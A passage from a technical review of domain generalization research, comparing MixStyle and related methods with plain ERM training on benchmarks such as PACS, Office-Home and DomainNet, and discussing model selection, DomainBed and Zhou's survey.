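| PACS | 79.8, 82.6 (+2.8) | 84.2, 85.2 (+1.0) | – | – |
| VLCS | 75.8, 75.2 (−0.6) | 77.3, 77.9 (+0.6) | 75.4, 75.3 (−0.1) | 77.6, 77.5 (−0.1) |
| Office-Home | 60.6, 59.6 (−1.0) | 67.6, 60.4 (−7.2) | – | – |
| Terra Incognita | 38.8, 40.9 (+2.1) | 47.8, 44.0 (−3.8) | – | – |
| DomainNet | 35.3, 33.9 (−1.4) | 44.0, 34.0 (−10.0) | – | – |
| Average | 58.1, 58.4 (+0.3) | 64.2, 60.3 (−3.9) | – | – |

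The ResNet-18 gain on PACS looks solid. It is several times the reported error of 0.4 points on each figure, and it remains when the software, augmentation and optimizer settings change. It is also close to the 3.3-point gain that Zhou's team found with random partners.

With the larger network, the evidence for a gain on PACS is much weaker. ERM's 84.2% in this comparison is somewhat low. The ICLR version of DomainBed reports 85.5% for ERM, and Cha and colleagues themselves got 85.3% in a separate PACS experiment with a different data split. MixStyle's 85.2% is no better than either. Stronger pretrained features may already provide some of the robustness that MixStyle adds to a ResNet-18, but one re-run isn't enough to tell.

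The large losses in the ResNet-50 test probably overstate MixStyle's weakness. On Office-Home, Zhou and colleagues put MixStyle only after blocks 1 and 2, and pairing images at random worked better than pairing them by domain label. The re-run used the PACS settings for both placement and pairing. A fuller search could also have limited the losses, because MixStyle with an activation probability of zero is just ERM. With a wide enough range and a reliable selection rule, a search should have come close to ERM's score on DomainNet rather than ten points below it. Still, someone who applies the PACS settings to a new dataset could easily see similar losses.

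The training recipe also affects accuracy on Office-Home more than MixStyle does. Zhou's vanilla ResNet-18 scores 64.7%, while ERM with the same network scores 60.6% in DomainBed. That 4.1-point gap is about five times the largest gain Zhou's team reported for MixStyle on this dataset.

### Where style is what changes, and where it isn't

MixStyle should help most when the domains differ in color, texture and lighting but show otherwise similar objects, as they do in PACS. The VLCS domains are all collections of photographs, which differ more in content and framing, and the four comparisons on VLCS range from −0.6 to +0.6. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that MixStyle may be less effective against geometric changes such as rotation or a new viewpoint. They suggested that this explains the small gain on Office-Home, where, for example, beds in the art, product and real-world domains look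 alike except for the angle.

DomainNet is a problem for this account. Its six domains include clipart, paintings, sketches and photos, so style varies a great deal, but MixStyle lost to ERM in both tests. The number of classes is one possible reason. In the ResNet-50 re-run, MixStyle gained on the datasets with 5 and 7 classes and lost by more as the number rose to 10, 65 and 345. Telling apart hundreds of kinds of objects may require the color and texture cues that MixStyle scrambles. MixStyle may also slow learning, which would matter on DomainNet because even the extended training made only about six passes through the data. Neither re-run distinguishes between these explanations.

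A more recent test on aerial images supports the view that the benefit depends on the target. Almouradi and Aptoula (2026), in *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, combined three image collections labeled for six kinds of content, such as buildings, water and ships. They trained a ResNet-50 on two collections, tested it on the third, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their selection rule resembles leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Because holding out one of two sources leaves only one for training, they paired the remaining source with a heavily altered copy of itself. They ran 40 search trials for optimizer settings shared by all methods and 20 more for each method's own settings.

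The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model ranks the images that contain a label above those that don't. MixStyle averaged 69.5% and ERM 66.5%. MixStyle beat ERM by 6.7 points on the UCM collection and by 3.1 on DFC15, although ERM's DFC15 score varied widely between seeds. On AID, MixStyle scored 0.7 points below ERM. AID contains images from many sensors and resolutions, and Almouradi and Aptoula suggest that its styles already overlap with those of the other two collections, so style augmentation has less room to help.

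The same experiment included SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps. SWAD beat MixStyle by 6.6 points in a five-dataset comparison run by SWAD's inventors, but on the aerial images it scored 3.3 points below MixStyle and slightly below ERM. The aerial result is therefore good evidence that MixStyle can help a ResNet-50 under a fair selection rule, but we can infer little from it about how MixStyle would rank on DomainBed's datasets.

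Results on medical images are more mixed. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, Tang and colleagues report averages of 93.4% for ERM and 93.6% for MixStyle. Compared with ERM, MixStyle scored 3.6 points higher on one hospital and 1.3 and 1.7 points lower on two others.

### Person re-identification and a video game

DomainBed covers only image classification, but Zhou's team also tested MixStyle on two other tasks. One was person re-identification, in which a system gets a picture of someone and has to find pictures of the same person from other cameras. They trained on one dataset, Market1501 or Duke, and tested on the other, so the network had not been trained on images from the test cameras. The scores are again mAP, which here is higher when the correct matches are ranked first.

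With a ResNet-50 trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke, MixStyle with random partners raised mAP from 19.3 to 23.8. When the network was trained on Duke and tested on Market1501, mAP rose from 20.4 to 24.1. MixStyle also improved OSNet, a network designed for person re-identification, by 1.3 and 3.8 points. Random erasing, a common augmentation in this field that blanks out rectangles in the image, lowered the ResNet-50's score by 4 to 5 points.

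These results matter for the comparison with DomainBed because they show a gain on the larger network, where the PACS evidence is weak. The question of how the settings were chosen applies here too. Placing MixStyle after other combinations of the first three blocks would still give a gain when testing on Duke, but of 1.3 to 3.3 points instead of 4.5.

The second task was Coinrun, a video game in which a character collects coins and avoids obstacles. Zhou's team trained agents by reinforcement learning on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. Adding MixStyle to a baseline that already used weight decay and data augmentation improved test performance and reduced variation between runs. It also improved IBAC-SNI, a stronger method that injects noise selectively during training. Since the game has no obvious domain labels, MixStyle used random partners in all of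 these experiments.

### What the longer paper adds

Most of the new experiments by Zhou and colleagues concern training with few labels or with unlabeled images. On PACS, MixStyle raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.7% with ten labeled images per class in each source domain, and from 54.8% to 61.1% with five. Both gains are about six points, roughly twice the gain with full labels. DDAIG scored slightly below vanilla training in both cases. On Office-Home, MixStyle's gains with few labels were only 0.3 and 0.9 points.

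The paper also extends MixStyle to unlabeled images. The network predicts their labels, and the method keeps the most confident predictions and mixes styles between labeled and unlabeled images. On PACS with ten labels per class, the extension reached 81.2%, compared with 77.1% for FixMatch, the method it builds on. Further experiments test domain adaptation, so their results are not comparable with DomainBed's.

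The longer paper does not respond to DomainBed or cite it, and its classification tests without target images all use a ResNet-18. It says that MixStyle's placement is arguably the only setting that needs tuning, and that the right placement for a new task is unclear. It proposes an automatic search over layers as future work, but that search would still need to score each placement without looking at the test domain.

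## What does Zhou's survey say about evaluation and model selection?

Zhou's survey did not cover model selection until a revision in August 2022, two years after DomainBed came out. In that revision, Zhou and his coauthors accepted DomainBed's main finding that specialized methods often do no better than plain training (ERM) when the networks are large and thoroughly tuned. But they also credited DomainBed with a conclusion about cross-validation that DomainBed's results contradict, and they kept an earlier claim that data augmentation beats two other families of methods.

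### How the advice changed between 2021 and 2022

Zhou, Liu and colleagues' survey appeared in March 2021, and they revised it several times. The fourth version, *Domain Generalization in Vision*, dates from July 2021. The only evaluation protocol they describe in it is leave-one-domain-out testing, which they call "straightforward". They don't discuss how to choose hyperparameters or a checkpoint, and their 229 references don't include DomainBed, which had been public for a year.

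In the August 2022 version of their survey, retitled *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) call model selection "a crucial step in the evaluation pipeline" and credit DomainBed with identifying its importance. They list DomainBed's three selection criteria and advise researchers to test several network architectures and to compare methods under the same selection criterion.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as valid benchmarking, but Zhou and his coauthors, in summarizing their work, only ask researchers to use it "with care". The survey also doesn't recommend any of the three selection criteria or repeat DomainBed's request that every new method come with its own selection rule. A shared rule makes a comparison fairer, but someone who wants to use a method still needs to know how to tune it.

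The advice also doesn't cover tuning effort, so a researcher could follow it and still try 100 settings for a new method and only one for ERM. It doesn't cover pretrained weights, which Yu later criticized.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish average accuracy over the held-out domains, the usual measure, from accuracy on the worst of them. The choice of measure matters for Zhou's own methods. The table shows the gains of those methods over his vanilla baseline, calculated from the per-domain results in the earlier section.

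| Method | PACS, average | PACS, worst domain | Office-Home, average | Office-Home, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDAIG | +3.6 | +5.5 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| L2A-OT | +3.3 | +4.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| DAEL | +3.9 | +5.2 | +1.4 | +5.7 |

Most of the gains grow, and DDAIG overtakes DAEL on PACS. A score from one domain is noisier than an average of four, so the order of the methods means little. But someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad failure would find these methods more attractive than they look from the averages.

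### A conclusion credited to the wrong paper

A theory section added in the survey's 2022 version credits DomainBed with finding that "properly regularized" ERM with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is a strong baseline. DomainBed did find that ERM is strong, but in the July 2020 version of DomainBed, which the survey cites, ERM averaged about three points lower with cross-validation than with training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also did not include regularization among the four reasons they suggested for ERM's good results.

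The claim comes from the other paper cited in the same sentence, by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022). *Finding lost DG*, later retitled *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, recommends this combination of regularized ERM and cross-validation over domains. Zhou and colleagues wrote in the survey that the paper "echoes" DomainBed's findings, but Li and colleagues describe their own result on validation as the opposite of DomainBed's. Hospedales is also a coauthor of DDAIG and L2A-OT.

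Li and colleagues start from a bound on the error that a model will make on new domains. Suppose there are *n* source domains with *m* examples each, all drawn from one distribution over domains, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model *f* in a class F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here L(f) is the expected loss on a new domain and L̂(f) is the average training loss. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random noise. A more flexible class fits the training data better but has a higher R. The bound for learning from a single distribution is similar but has only one complexity term. The extra term, R_n, depends on the number of domains, which is usually much smaller than the number of images. Li and colleagues conclude that overfitting is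 a greater risk when a model must work on new domains, so the best model should be simpler and more strongly regularized.

The bound is too loose to predict accuracy on a benchmark like PACS. With three source domains and 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 2.6, though the loss cannot exceed 1. That term doesn't drop below 1 until there are about 20 source domains. The theory therefore suggests a direction for tuning, but experiments have to show whether it helps.

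For these, Li and colleagues avoided the difficulty of tuning deep networks. They took fixed image features from DINO, a family of networks pretrained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on top. This left one setting to tune, the strength of regularization, and they could search it densely. The best strength for unseen domains was always greater than the best for the source domains. They then let each selection rule choose the strength, using features from a larger and a smaller DINO network. The resulting accuracies on unseen domains were:

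| Dataset | Larger network, cross-validation | Larger network, training-domain validation | Smaller network, cross-validation | Smaller network, training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 91.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 33.1 |

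Cross-validation is clearly better on PACS, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (synthetic images of car interiors), and the two rules are about equal on VLCS and Office-Home. The PACS result is the opposite of what DomainBed found for ERM. Li and colleagues call their finding decisive and blame the difference on DomainBed's search, which they consider too small and noisy to tune deep networks reliably.

That explanation is plausible, and most of DomainBed's overall gap between the two rules came from Colored MNIST. But a linear classifier with one setting is much easier to tune than a ResNet with a learning rate, batch size, weight decay and stopping point to choose during fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that cross-validation works better when the search is precise, but it doesn't show that the same holds for the networks in Zhou's papers.

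Li and colleagues also suggest why so many specialized methods score about the same as ERM. They trained small two-layer networks on fixed ResNet-18 features with ERM and seven other methods, none of them Zhou's, then measured the complexity of each trained network. Accuracy on unseen domains depended on complexity in much the same way for every method. ERM alone covered a similar range of accuracy, about six points on PACS, when stopped at different points in training. This suggests that a specialized method may help mainly by regularizing the network, and that well-tuned ERM can get the same benefit.

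### The continued case for data synthesis

Both the 2022 revision of the survey and the earlier version state that methods that directly augment the source data have outperformed domain alignment (the approach of CORAL) and meta-learning (that of MLDG). The survey cites two papers for this: Zhou's own L2A-OT paper and an early version of SWAD, by Cha and colleagues.

DomainBed's results don't fit this ranking well, since CORAL had the best averages in the ICLR version. MixStyle fell below ERM on average when Cha and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50. The ranking is easier to defend for small networks on PACS, where domains differ mainly in style.

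Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt alignment. Features that stay the same across photos, art and cartoons may not stay the same in sketches if the training data has no sketches. They raise the same objection to meta-learning and suggest combining both methods with augmentation. But the objection also applies to synthesis. L2A-OT, for example, makes its synthetic domains differ from the sources, but the target may differ from the sources in another way.

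The survey makes more modest claims about what synthesis has achieved so far. It lists learning to synthesize new domains as a promising direction, since nobody can collect data from every possible domain, but says existing results have "much room for improvements". The two works it cites there are L2A-OT and MixStyle, so this judgment applies to Zhou's own research. It also acknowledges that methods like DDAIG and L2A-OT need a lot of computation because they train heavy image-to-image networks. These remarks were in the July 2021 version, so they weren't a reaction to DomainBed.

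### Benchmarks where every shift is of the same kind

Zhou and colleagues make another point in both versions that has consequences for model selection, although they don't discuss those consequences. Most benchmarks have what they call homogeneous domain shift, in which the source domains differ from each other in the same way that they differ from the target. In PACS, photos, cartoons and sketches all differ in style. In Rotated MNIST, only the angle changes. Real targets are less predictable. A model trained on photos, art and sketches might have to recognize objects from a new viewpoint, which Zhou and colleagues call heterogeneous shift.

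Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation depends on the held-out domain differing from the training domains in much the same way as the test domain does. A model's accuracy on unseen cartoons may predict its accuracy on unseen sketches partly because both tests involve a change of style. The same procedure could choose a poor model for images taken from a new camera angle. Training-domain validation doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't use an unseen domain.

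Benchmarks whose domains differ mainly in one property also favor methods that vary that property during training. For example, PACS domains differ mainly in image style, which MixStyle varies. A high score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle new viewpoints or backgrounds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw a different distinction between their datasets. They argue that in most of them, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. Colored MNIST is the exception, because the relation between color and label reverses. A method can handle new styles well and still fail on this kind of change, so an average over both kinds of dataset can hide which change the method handles well.

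### Zhou's own tests after the revision

Zhou followed much of the survey's advice in his next domain generalization study, published a month after the revision. In *On-Device Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study networks small enough for phones and simpler devices. They cite DomainBed to show that ERM is a strong baseline and that model selection matters. They state one rule for all methods, which is to train for up to 100 epochs and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out source data. This is training-domain validation, not the cross-validation that the survey's theory section praises. They also test three architectures with 0.74 to 1.5 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million.

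Zhou and colleagues built a new main benchmark from seven existing image collections. They used a network trained to recognize places to sort the images of each class into ten groups with similar visual context, then randomly assigned half of the groups to training and half to testing. The resulting shifts include background, viewpoint, pose and style, so the benchmark covers far more than PACS. But the shift is still homogeneous in the survey's sense, because with a random split the training groups differ from each other in the same ways that they differ from the test groups.

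DOSCO-2k, the smaller version of this benchmark, allows 1,600 training and 400 validation images per collection. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains with MobileNetV3-Small, the largest of the three small networks. EFDMix is related to MixStyle and also mixes features between images.

| Method | DOSCO-2k | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| RSC | 43.9 | 71.5 | 53.2 |
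| MixStyle | 44.1 | 73.0 | 53.9 |
| EFDMix | 44.4 | 74.7 | 53.8 |
| Distillation | 47.4 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| OKD | 50.5 | 76.8 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-50 teacher | 60.2 | 82.1 | 64.9 |

MixStyle gains only 0.7 points on PACS here and nothing on Office-Home. On DOSCO-2k, it beats ERM by 4.0 points on cars but loses by 2.1 on mammals. With the two smaller networks, both MixStyle and EFDMix fall below ERM on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no domain generalization method they tested consistently beats ERM. This is a more direct concession than the survey's, because it comes from Zhou's own experiments and concerns his own method.

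Distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", worked better. OKD, the new method in the paper, extends this to distorted images. It blends and cuts together training images until they no longer look like ordinary source data, and trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on them too. Zhou's approach therefore still relies heavily on data synthesis, but the teacher now supplies the training signal for the synthetic images.

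The paper includes the kind of control that would have helped with DAEL. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary distillation on the same distorted images, without the extra imitation term. Accuracy on DOSCO-2k rose from 47.4% to 48.7%, compared with 50.5% for OKD. Augmentation therefore seems to account for about 1.3 of OKD's 3.1-point improvement and the new term for the other 1.8, although Zhou and colleagues take the result as proof that augmentation doesn't explain the improvement.

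Zhou and colleagues selected OKD's design less strictly than its checkpoints. In a speech experiment, they compared three ways of distorting the audio, which scored 65.9%, 66.7% and 67.1%, and reported the best score as OKD's result. They appear to have made that choice on test data. This matters little here, since even the lowest score beats ordinary distillation's 64.8%. For images, they chose the default distortion by comparing results on DOSCO-2k, so the gains over distillation of 3.2 points on PACS and 3.6 on Office-Home are cleaner evidence.

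The study doesn't settle how Zhou's earlier methods compare with strong plain training. It covers only methods that need no domain labels, which excludes DDAIG, L2A-OT and DAEL, and it doesn't test MixStyle on a large network. It also uses fixed training settings, whereas DomainBed searches for good ones. The ResNet-50 teacher scores 82.1% on PACS and 64.9% on Office-Home, about three points below DomainBed's ERM with the same architecture, so the training recipe could probably have been improved.

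### Is plain training still hard to beat?

Later work supports the survey's concession about ERM but distinguishes accuracy from robustness. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that ERM is more accurate on unseen domains than specialized methods on most problems. However, the specialized methods usually lose less accuracy between the source domains and the unseen ones. For example, if ERM scores 95% on the sources and 82% on the target, while another method scores 90% and 80%, the other method has the smaller drop (10 points instead of 13), but ERM is still the better choice for the target.

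The paper's explanation is that many methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, for example for features that reveal the domain, and minimizing the sum of the two can make the network worse at the task itself. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible, and reports significant improvements on images, text and graphs. This explanation is more about penalties than augmentation, so it applies less to MixStyle or L2A-OT than to methods such as IRM.

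Researchers have also strengthened the baseline with ERM++, which a new method now has to beat to show a real advance. A method can still beat standard ERM on a particular task, as MixStyle did on aerial images.
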